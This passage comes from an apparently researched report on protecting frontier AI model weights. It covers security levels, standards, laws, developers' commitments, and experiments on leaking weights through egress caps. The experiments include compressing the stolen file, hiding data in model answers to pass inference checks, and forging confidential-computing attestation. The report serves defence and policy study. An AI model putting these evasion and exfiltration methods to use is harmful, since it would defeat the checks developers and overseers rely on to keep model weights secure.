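- At ISL4 it separates the compartments by encryption, shields rooms against radio signals, restricts foreign travel and asks staff to report personal relationships. Programmers lose any AI coding assistant that runs on outside servers.
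- At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. All work on the insights happens at approved sites, possibly with living quarters.

These levels supplement the weight-security levels, and a company can aim for a different level for each. It might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could adopt the first three levels and remain recognisable. They expect levels 4 and 5 to change how the organisation works, more painfully than the equivalent protection for weights would. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent. A developer that adopted them might protect its current lead but slow the research needed for its next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate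 how much research would slow.

Their panel was not well placed to do so. The 20 participants either attended a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco or submitted answers separately. Only one was listed as an AI research specialist. Most worked in security, and three were experts in human-intelligence attacks. Participants' backgrounds also affected their answers. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential. A panel with a different mix might have moved these measures up or down a level.

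The scores also differ in meaning from those in the weights study because they come from yes-or-no ratings. A high score means that many participants thought an attack was feasible, not that it would usually succeed.

### Could anyone keep out a determined state?

Some of RAND's interviewees claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought SL3 would be enough against everyone.

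Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND lists breaches at several US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme, and IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently get into high-security government systems. Isolating a network from the internet helps less than it might seem. RAND cites a security company's count of 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests on classified networks, which should have no contact with the internet, detected unintended communication about 300 times a year.

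A list of security measures protects only against the methods its writers thought of. The 2026 list added separate entries for seduction and front companies, two old espionage techniques that had none in the 2024 list. RAND assumes that states have methods its experts don't know about.

Sceptics also doubt that any company would adopt SL5 in full. They expect managers to reject true isolation and a fully trusted supply chain, then install something weaker and call it equivalent. Commercial incentives favour weaker security. Developers earn their money by keeping models online, and IAPS argues that companies will spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. IAPS also found that new AI data centres were not on course to withstand advanced state attackers. Even SL3 would disrupt current practice, because RAND says it forbids the full access to weights that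 popular debugging and research tools need.

The usual reply is that partial protection can delay a theft long enough to matter, because weights are slow to move and go out of date. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because of their size. At SL5, RAND would let no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network. At that rate, the compressed copy of a two-terabyte model would take ten months to steal, even if the thief used the entire allowance. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open ones in early 2026. If open models keep that pace, the stolen model might be only slightly better than a freely available one by the time the thief has all of it.

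Better security also forces a state to choose its targets. By RAND's definitions, a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. It could still steal weights from a developer at SL4, but it would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations on that company instead of on a rival's military.

The sceptics are probably right that no developer can promise to keep its weights from a sufficiently determined state. That is a poor reason to stop at SL2, where one bribed employee may be enough to steal them. Limiting the connection's speed delays thieves only if they have to use that connection. Someone who walks out with a drive, or tampers with the device that enforces the limit, does not have to wait ten months. A training secret that fits in a hundred words would pass through any of these limits in seconds.

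## Security standards, legal duties and what developers say they do

RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop each class of attacker, but they are not binding. Since 2024, engineers have started turning the levels into detailed standards, the European Union and California have passed laws that cover weight security, and most of the largest developers have published commitments. These documents are good evidence of what people have asked for and promised, but much weaker evidence of how well any company protects its weights today, because few outsiders have inspected the systems and published what they found.

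### Standards for AI data centres

AI developers can already follow general security standards. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the think tank FAI studied the most widely used ones and found them effective for ordinary computing but not designed for AI training. An ordinary company can use a security device to inspect traffic entering and leaving its network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, at speeds that may make inspection impractical. Training runs also save checkpoints, snapshots of the model that let engineers resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the weights, and FAI found that existing standards do not adequately cover how to protect it.

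FAI recommended writing overlays, which list only the additions and changes to an existing standard, so a company that already follows the standard can immediately see what is new. The most demanding overlay so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026). It builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

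Thiergart and her co-authors wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose technical group has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on what developers can't add quickly, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce.

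In Thiergart and colleagues' design, all work on the protected models takes place on a network with no outside connections. Isolated areas of the network, called weight enclaves, hold every system that handles the weights directly, and these systems run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits outgoing data, even if nobody detects the thief. The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that handle secret intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions where the threat warrants it. Staff have one of five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest level can enter the protected zones without an escort, though they must still work in pairs.

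The cap on outgoing data would disrupt a practice that is becoming common. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places so that they can train one model together. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and an uncompressed set of updates can be as large as the weights themselves, or 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. The SL5 draft tells companies to set the cap according to the size of the model. At the 50 gigabytes a month that RAND suggested for SL5, a single exchange would take

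2,000 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes a month = 40 months.

Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to use encrypted drives for larger transfers between enclaves. They accept that this may rule out training across several sites, and they list the problem among their open questions.

Nothing on the SL5 network is open to the public, so a model there could not serve customers directly. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less over time, because they think a frontier model's value will come increasingly from research it does inside the company. If they are wrong, a developer that adopts SL5 would have to keep its best model from paying customers. RAND proposed tamper-resistant devices to try to avoid this choice between security and serving customers.

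Other parts of the draft depend on things that companies cannot yet buy or do. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its buildings, whereas a government official accredits the intelligence facilities that the draft is modelled on. A developer could therefore claim to meet the building rules without any outside check.

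The acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not mean they endorse the contents. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from IST, which hosts the project, says that best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5 and, on the default path, probably won't before AI automates much of AI research.

NIST's own draft is broader and less demanding. Guo and Tomlinson published it for comment in July 2026 as Special Publication 800-239, and the comment period closed on 25 September. They recommend "zero trust", in which the system keeps checking every user, device and program, even those already inside the network. They also recommend confidential computing, human approval before a model goes into service, and logging customers' queries that might reveal attempts to copy the model. They suggest that some high-security sites limit the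 rate of incoming and outgoing data.

Guo and Tomlinson overstate the protection zero trust offers when they write that it prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after breaking into one component. An intruder with a valid login and the right permissions can pass the checks. Uber's data leaked in the Fireworks breach because the attacker had the supplier's valid credentials. The draft also leaves out buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and personnel, which NIST is covering in related work.

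The NIST recommendations are voluntary for private companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), lawyers at the US firm Wiley Rein say they might become conditions of federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), also known as TS 104 033, is a finished technical specification from the European standards body ETSI for people who design the systems that run AI models. It requires designers to block remote logins that have full control of the machine, make the machine check its own software at start-up, and keep customers who share a chip from reaching each other's data. It recommends that they make it possible to lock a model to particular chips, so that a copied file will not decrypt anywhere else, and that they detect attempts to steal a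 model through its answers.

A designer could therefore meet the specification while leaving out two of the defences most relevant to theft. ETSI (2026) says the specification supports compliance with the EU's AI Act, but meeting the specification does not show that a platform could withstand any particular class of attacker.

RAND has been working on a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists talks on this standard, the SL5 overlay and a separate framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An SL3 standard may be more useful in the next few years than one for SL5, because companies could reach SL3 without rebuilding their data centres.

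### What the law requires

The most direct legal duty is in Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" might mean. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They must also keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage, and check the backgrounds of people who could obtain them. The security duty lapses for a model less capable than one that anybody can already download, which fits the argument that a theft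 adds little danger when a better model is publicly available.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe that the code sets out extensive cybersecurity measures, while the Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse. They also criticise the Act's reliance on self-regulation and doubt that governments can pay for enough technical expertise to enforce it. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will interpret "adequate". Lawmakers have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027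 and August 2028, but those rules are separate from the duty to secure models.

California's Senate Bill 53, which came into force in January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. They must also comply with what they publish, as the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

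This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A company can therefore make compliance easier by promising less, and a careful lawyer might advise against naming an ambitious target.

The two laws also treat a successful theft differently. Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the removal of a model's weights. California counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign laboratory copied a model for its own research, the developer might have to report it to the EU but not to California. New York's governor signed a similar state law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

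The US government briefly tried to control model weights through export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mainly about chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ calculations or more, with exceptions for companies from the United States and some close allies. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

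Withdrawing the rule had a limited effect on protection against theft, because export licences govern lawful transfers, such as a company placing its model in a data centre abroad. The rule would have helped mainly by making security a condition of some of those transfers. The US government has since turned to voluntary standards. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's draft is one response.

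### What developers promise

METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies in December 2025. All the policies except that of the South Korean company Naver covered the security of weights. Eight also set out conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. None of the twelve companies was from mainland China, although China's Zhipu AI was among the sixteen companies that agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies.

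The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy. For the other US companies, it uses the versions that METR listed: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

| Developer | Commitment on weights | Attacker it aims to stop | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections; research stronger ones | Mainly attackers without state backing; sophisticated insiders excluded since 2025 | External review of its Risk Reports |
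| OpenAI | Security controls during development for models that reach its "High" risk threshold | Left to the company's own analysis of threats | Third-party security audits |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security from SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | From professional hackers to standard state operations | General accountability provisions |
| Meta | Access limited to a small team for high-risk models, with protection against hacking | Hacking and exfiltration in general | General accountability provisions |
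| xAI | Security sufficient to protect critical model information | A "motivated non-state actor" | General accountability provisions |
| DeepSeek | No policy on METR's list; publishes the weights of its main models | None stated | None stated |

Google DeepMind's entry is the easiest to test, because RAND has described what each level involves. The phrase "hacking and exfiltration" could mean almost any standard of protection. Meta also limits its promise for models in its highest risk category, saying it will prevent theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". DeepSeek gives its weights away and has no need to guard them after release, so its position is less odd than it looks in the table.

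Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most detailed of the developers' policies on what the company will not promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company has committed to maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

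Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 that gives some idea of what those protections involve. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and they would have to give a reason, use a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. The company would sweep its offices for hidden listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders. The plan resembles parts of RAND's SL3, though Anthropic did not claim that it met that level.

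Anthropic mentions security "roughly in line with" SL4 only in its recommendations to the industry. It thinks developers would probably need that level once a model can replace the scarce specialists who design new biological weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Thiergart and colleagues name a developer approaching fully automated AI research as the main case for SL5. Anthropic therefore recommends one level lower than the task force, which its own security staff advised. Under RAND's definitions, only a developer at SL5 could withstand a leading state that treats the theft as one of its top priorities.

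Anthropic has loosened its commitments at least twice. Its ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under a government's direction or pressure. On 14 May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The change made the standard easier to meet, and excluded a kind of attacker that RAND's experts considered a serious danger.

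The bigger change was the rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026. Under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from an AI governance research centre, reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment and turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation, but did not lower any protection already in place. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the rewrite abandoned many earlier commitments. Both accounts can be right, because the company weakened its promises about future models without removing existing protections.

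Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This argument is more convincing for pausing than for security. A company that pauses may lose its lead, but it could guard its weights better and keep working, though more slowly and at greater expense. Still, SL4 would change how a company operates, and the extra protection does less good if a spy can steal a similar model from a rival with weaker defences. Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

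Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic has promised that at least one independent expert will review its Risk Reports, which set out its view of the dangers of its models. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has had the power to approve its choice of reviewers. Reviewers can find weak reasoning or missing evidence, but reading a report doesn't test whether someone could break in. OpenAI has promised security audits, which are closer to a direct test, but customers and the public would learn little from them if the results stay private.

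The best public estimate of where the companies stood is informal. In *Security*, a conference talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate. As leader of the task force, which works with the companies' security teams, Thiergart had better access than most, but the estimate is now more than eighteen months old.

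### Advice to governments and the argument over cost

If companies cannot reach the higher levels alone, governments could force them to try, help them, or both. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four approaches, drawing on a study of seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

The strictest of the four approaches would be a law requiring developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and the power to suspend operations. The second would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government. In the third, an industry body would certify companies that volunteered. The fourth would leave companies to regulate themselves, with government help. Mitch and colleagues rate the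 first highest for security and the last lowest. They also expect the first to burden industry most and the last to impose no burden. These are judgements based on case studies and interviews, not measurements.

Even under the lightest approach, Mitch and colleagues suggest that governments share intelligence about threats, help write standards, and give developers access to government penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes. A company can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but it needs government help to check intelligence files for contact with foreign spies.

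IAPS also recommends that companies report near misses as well as successful attacks to governments, and suggests bringing AI data centres under US rules on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Officials could then warn other developers about an attack method before it succeeds. IAPS proposes two new programme managers at DARPA, the US military's research agency, one for the security of AI hardware and one for its physical supply chain. It also wants governments to find out which data-centre components come from China and move production to more trusted places.

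IAPS recommended that NIST's Computer Security Division and CAISI develop a standard for AI data centres together. That work has begun, and the July 2026 draft has one author from each. IAPS wanted the standard to start with current best practice and advance in stages to protection against attacks by states. The draft is an early step, since it analyses threats and offers basic recommendations.

The British government has asked industry how to secure AI infrastructure. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026) urged the government to rely on protection built into hardware. The consortium's members include companies that make and sell this technology. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current chips, which is a reason not to rely on hardware protection alone.

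The main objection to strict rules is that they could slow down the companies they are meant to protect. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out of the market and harm US competitiveness. Thiergart said in a talk that many of the best engineers at US developers are not US citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that dividing up knowledge as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart also said that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre in the desert.

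Supporters of regulation reply that developers will spend too little on security as long as other people bear much of the loss from a theft, which is the usual economic argument for regulating. IAPS adds that building protection into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Hundreds of billions of dollars are going into new sites, so waiting for proof of a theft before requiring protection could cost more than requiring it now.

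To address the worry about small firms, Mitch and colleagues propose proportionate requirements, matched to the risk and to what a company can manage. A start-up with a modest model would face few of them. The SL5 Task Force's approach also reduces the immediate cost, because a developer would pay early for suitable buildings and chips but could put off the most disruptive working practices until it had a model that needed them.

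These answers work better for measures that protect buildings and chips than for restrictions on staff. A shielded room is a one-time expense, but a rule that stops researchers from discussing their work slows them every day. A sensible first law might therefore require inspections, incident reports and secure construction from the few companies with the most capable models, and postpone the strictest limits on staff until there is better evidence of how much they hinder research.

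## Experiments on moving weights out of a guarded data centre

An intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to get them past any egress limit, the cap on outgoing data that RAND and the SL5 draft both rely on. Researchers have tested how well a cap works when the thief compresses the weights first, and how much more protection it gives when the developer also checks the model's outgoing answers. Chip makers sell hardware that encrypts the weights inside the machine, but other researchers have found several ways to bypass it.

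### How long a leak takes

The time depends on the size of the file, the traffic that the developer permits each day, and the share of that traffic that the thief can use:

days to leak the model = size of the file ÷ (permitted traffic per day × usable share)

The usable share is below 100% because inspection software would detect a stream of raw numbers where customers expect text. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls the server, hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collects them through fake customer accounts.

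A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice. If the chance of detection is p each day, the thief's chance of going undetected for T days is (1 − p)^T. With p at 2%, this chance is 98% after one day and about 13% after 100 days.

Brown and colleagues filled in these quantities for a model like GPT-4, which they took to have 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. At the top of their ranges, the attacker controls 200,000 of 100 million daily accounts and can use a tenth of the traffic. Those assumptions give the following times:

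| What an average user receives each day | Full file | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues put the daily chance of detection at 0.1%, which is little more than a guess. At that rate, a thief limited to text would have about a 0.2% chance of getting the full file out unnoticed, and an 83% chance with the compressed file.

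A service that streams video sends out so much data that a traffic cap high enough to allow it gives almost no protection. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text. Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing traffic further by removing reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer, from whatever leaves the protected area. They accept that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output the cap must allow.

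### Compressing the stolen file

Engineers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to work well on every request, which limits how far they can compress it. A thief can compress a model further, because they can accept a damaged copy and repair it after the theft.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced groups of weights with approximations from a small shared table, which reduced the file from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. They then retrained the decompressed model on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

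As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model with random weights. It scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, so the restored model's knowledge came from the compressed file.

The exam score overstates how well the repair worked, because the restored model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. The probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. Results were weaker for the 7-billion-parameter version, whose score dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% with only seven-fold compression. Brown and colleagues retrained that model on a twentieth as much text, which may explain the difference, but they have not shown that 16-fold compression works on it.

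Their most alarming figure, 160-fold for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, is an extrapolation because they did not fully test the resulting model.

The saving also depends on how the developer stores the file. Kimi K3's published weights already take up little more than four bits per parameter, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would make the file about four times smaller, not 16.

Developers could try to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but its compressed file was only 3% to 10% larger. They also tried rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could undo the rearrangement for a single layer, although recovering the whole model this way looked much harder. Brown and colleagues preferred planting marks in the weights, which don't prevent theft but can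 help to identify a stolen copy.

### Checking the answers that leave

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the usable share instead. For each token, a language model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can repeat the draw and should nearly always get the same token. If an intruder has altered the answer to carry stolen data, some of the tokens will not match.

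In this design, the company logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server re-runs a random sample. The server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than writing it. The sample can also be small. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Even without tampering, answers do not always match, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In these tests, about 2% of tokens could reasonably have come out another way. An attacker who wants to pass the check can hide data only in the choice of those tokens, which limits how much any method can hide. If the check would accept k different tokens at a given position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ k bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two, compared with nearly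 17 for a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000.

The sum of these amounts is the most that anyone could hide in the answer. An attacker who tries to send more has to rely on guessing the rest, and each missing bit halves the chance of success.

Rinberg and colleagues ran 500 prompts from a collection of real chats through four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for stolen data, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long as if the attacker could use all of it. Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who could use only a tenth of the traffic even without the check, so it would slow that attacker by less.

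Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb of traffic per day", where the check lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200. These figures work only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and at that rate the theft would take eight days even without the check.

Rinberg and colleagues give the false positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags, as below 10⁻² in their abstract but as 10⁻²% in their list of contributions. The first figure means fewer than one token in 100, and the second means one in 10,000. Their charts use percentages, so the lower rate is more likely to be correct. Even at that rate, an honest answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing a flagged token. At the higher rate, almost every answer of that length would contain one. Security staff could not investigate every flag,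 so they would have to look for customers or machines with unusually many. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to combine the flags.

The check may also work less well on a busy commercial service. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, and the answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines, the figure was 0.2%. More variation between untampered answers leaves more room to hide data. They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft text for a larger one, and they acknowledge that it could let more data through.

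### Compression against checking

Neither paper combines the two results, but the arithmetic is simple. Take a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day:

- If the thief can use all the traffic, the theft takes 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 day.
- If the check reduces the usable share to 0.5%, only 5 gigabytes a day get out, and the theft takes 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days.
- If the thief first compresses the file 16-fold, to 62.5 gigabytes, the theft takes 62.5 ÷ 5 = 12.5 days.

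With a 2% daily chance of detection, the thief has about a 2% chance of going undetected for the 200 days the theft takes without compression (0.98²⁰⁰), and a 78% chance for the 12.5 days it takes with compression. Compression therefore undoes most of the benefit of checking. If the developer already stores the file compactly, so that it shrinks only four-fold, the theft takes 50 days and the thief has a 36% chance of going undetected.

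Better monitoring would also make theft harder. If the daily chance of detection rose to 10%, a thief who needed 12.5 days would have a 27% chance of finishing. Compressing the weights also takes a lot of computing on the developer's machines, which might expose the thief. Brown and colleagues leave this risk out of their calculation.

Both papers assume that the attacker already controls a server holding readable weights, though gaining that control may be the hardest part of the theft. They leave out insiders who could copy the weights to a drive. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude side channels and assume that the intruder cannot tamper with the logs, the checking server or the random seeds. An intruder who could choose the seeds might hide data in answers that pass the check.

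A developer could also lower the cap by compressing the answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by having a model rewrite them more concisely and then encoding the result efficiently. If customers accepted the shorter versions, the cap for text could be about 30 times lower.

In a more extreme experiment, a small model outside the protected area attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and the large model inside sends back only the answers, one bit each. With this help, Anthropic's small Haiku model solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and the larger Opus model had solved, depending on the test, though the 72% comes from just 12 problems. But Haiku did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, and did better on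 two. Most of the improvement seems to have come from letting the small model reconsider its work, so this method is not yet a good substitute for sending the full answer.

### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

A cap matters only if the intruder can read the weights. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent that, even if the intruder controls the software that runs the rest of the machine. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment.

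*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system for recent AI chips that protects the weights in the main processor, in the AI chip and on the links between chips. Before the AI chip releases its keys, the machine must pass a check called attestation, in which the hardware signs a report identifying itself and the software it is running.

The protection slows models somewhat. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two models on an older Nvidia chip and found a fairly steady loss of throughput. With the protection on, the larger model also reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests.

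Nvidia's system depends on similar protection in the main processor, which Intel or AMD supplies. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the main processor holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the AI chip, and can fully configure that chip. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model even if Nvidia's part works as designed.

### Attacks on the protection

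In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack of this kind in *TEE.fail*. They built a device that sits between a server's memory and its socket and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000, using some second-hand parts.

The recordings are useful because the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to work out the key used to vouch for an Intel machine. With that key they could sign false reports, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection. They demonstrated this on blockchain services and a chatbot interface, and did not steal a frontier model. But a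 developer that relied on the same reports could have sent its weights to an unprotected machine.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both this attack and Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, to deterministic encryption. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the encryption each time it wrote data, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that feature to protect up to a terabyte on servers, and AI models need the larger amount. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot fix current processors with an update. AMD explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan a fix either, because it never claimed that its product resists physical attacks.

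Varying the encryption would not be enough. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that makes a server's memory discard new data. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and continues without detecting the loss. The board runs at the memory's full speed, and an attacker could install it in minutes. On Intel machines, they used it to forge attestation reports.

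*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are harder targets because these attackers have to open the server. This is less reassuring for a developer that rents its servers, because it has to trust the cloud provider's technicians. One purpose of confidential computing was to make that trust unnecessary.

Some attacks need no physical access. In September 2026, *Mior* showed that malicious software controlling an AMD server could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from traces left inside AMD processors. Both attacks require a high level of control over the machine, but confidential computing is meant to withstand attackers who have that control.

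Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and fellow researchers found that an attacker could show a customer's software a valid attestation report from an uncompromised machine and then divert the connection to a compromised one. None of the seven ways they tried of tying the report to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

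The most direct experiment on weights is *GPUBreach* (2026), in which an attacker shares an AI chip with the victim and reads the victim's data from the chip's memory. The researchers copied weights from models of around 7 billion parameters and correctly identified which family each model came from, but they did not rebuild a working model. A frontier developer is unlikely to share its chips with strangers, so the attack matters more for smaller companies that rent part of a chip.

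### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues recommend a secure weight module, a sturdier version of the same idea. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank priorities for AI security. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the module eighth, but neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness.

Thiergart and colleagues describe what chips would need to offer this kind of protection. The casing must protect the keys, as well as the calculating parts and their memory, where the weights are readable. If the chip detects tampering, it could erase its secrets. It should also be able to shut out the main processor, which would remove the weakness that Chuang and colleagues used to defeat Nvidia's attestation. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as a promising example.

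An intruder could still extract the weights from a tamper-proof chip by combining several permitted operations. Current products have no defence against this. One answer would be to let the chip run only a small set of programs that engineers have checked both separately and in combination, but this would make it harder for researchers to try new methods.

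## Experiments on copying a model through its answers and preventing it

Egress limits and encrypted chips protect the file of weights, but someone copying a model through its API doesn't need that file. Researchers have tested two methods. In exact extraction, the attacker calculates the model's parameters from its answers. This can recover all the parameters of small, simple models, and in 2024 it recovered one layer of some commercial language models. Distillation instead trains a separate model on the answers. It is the bigger threat to today's large models, and most of the defences researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 did little to prevent it.

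### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the prediction services that companies such as Amazon and BigML were then selling. A customer might send a list of numbers describing a loan applicant and get back a decision with a confidence score. One common kind of model, logistic regression, multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability p:

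p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x stands for the inputs and w for the weights. Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

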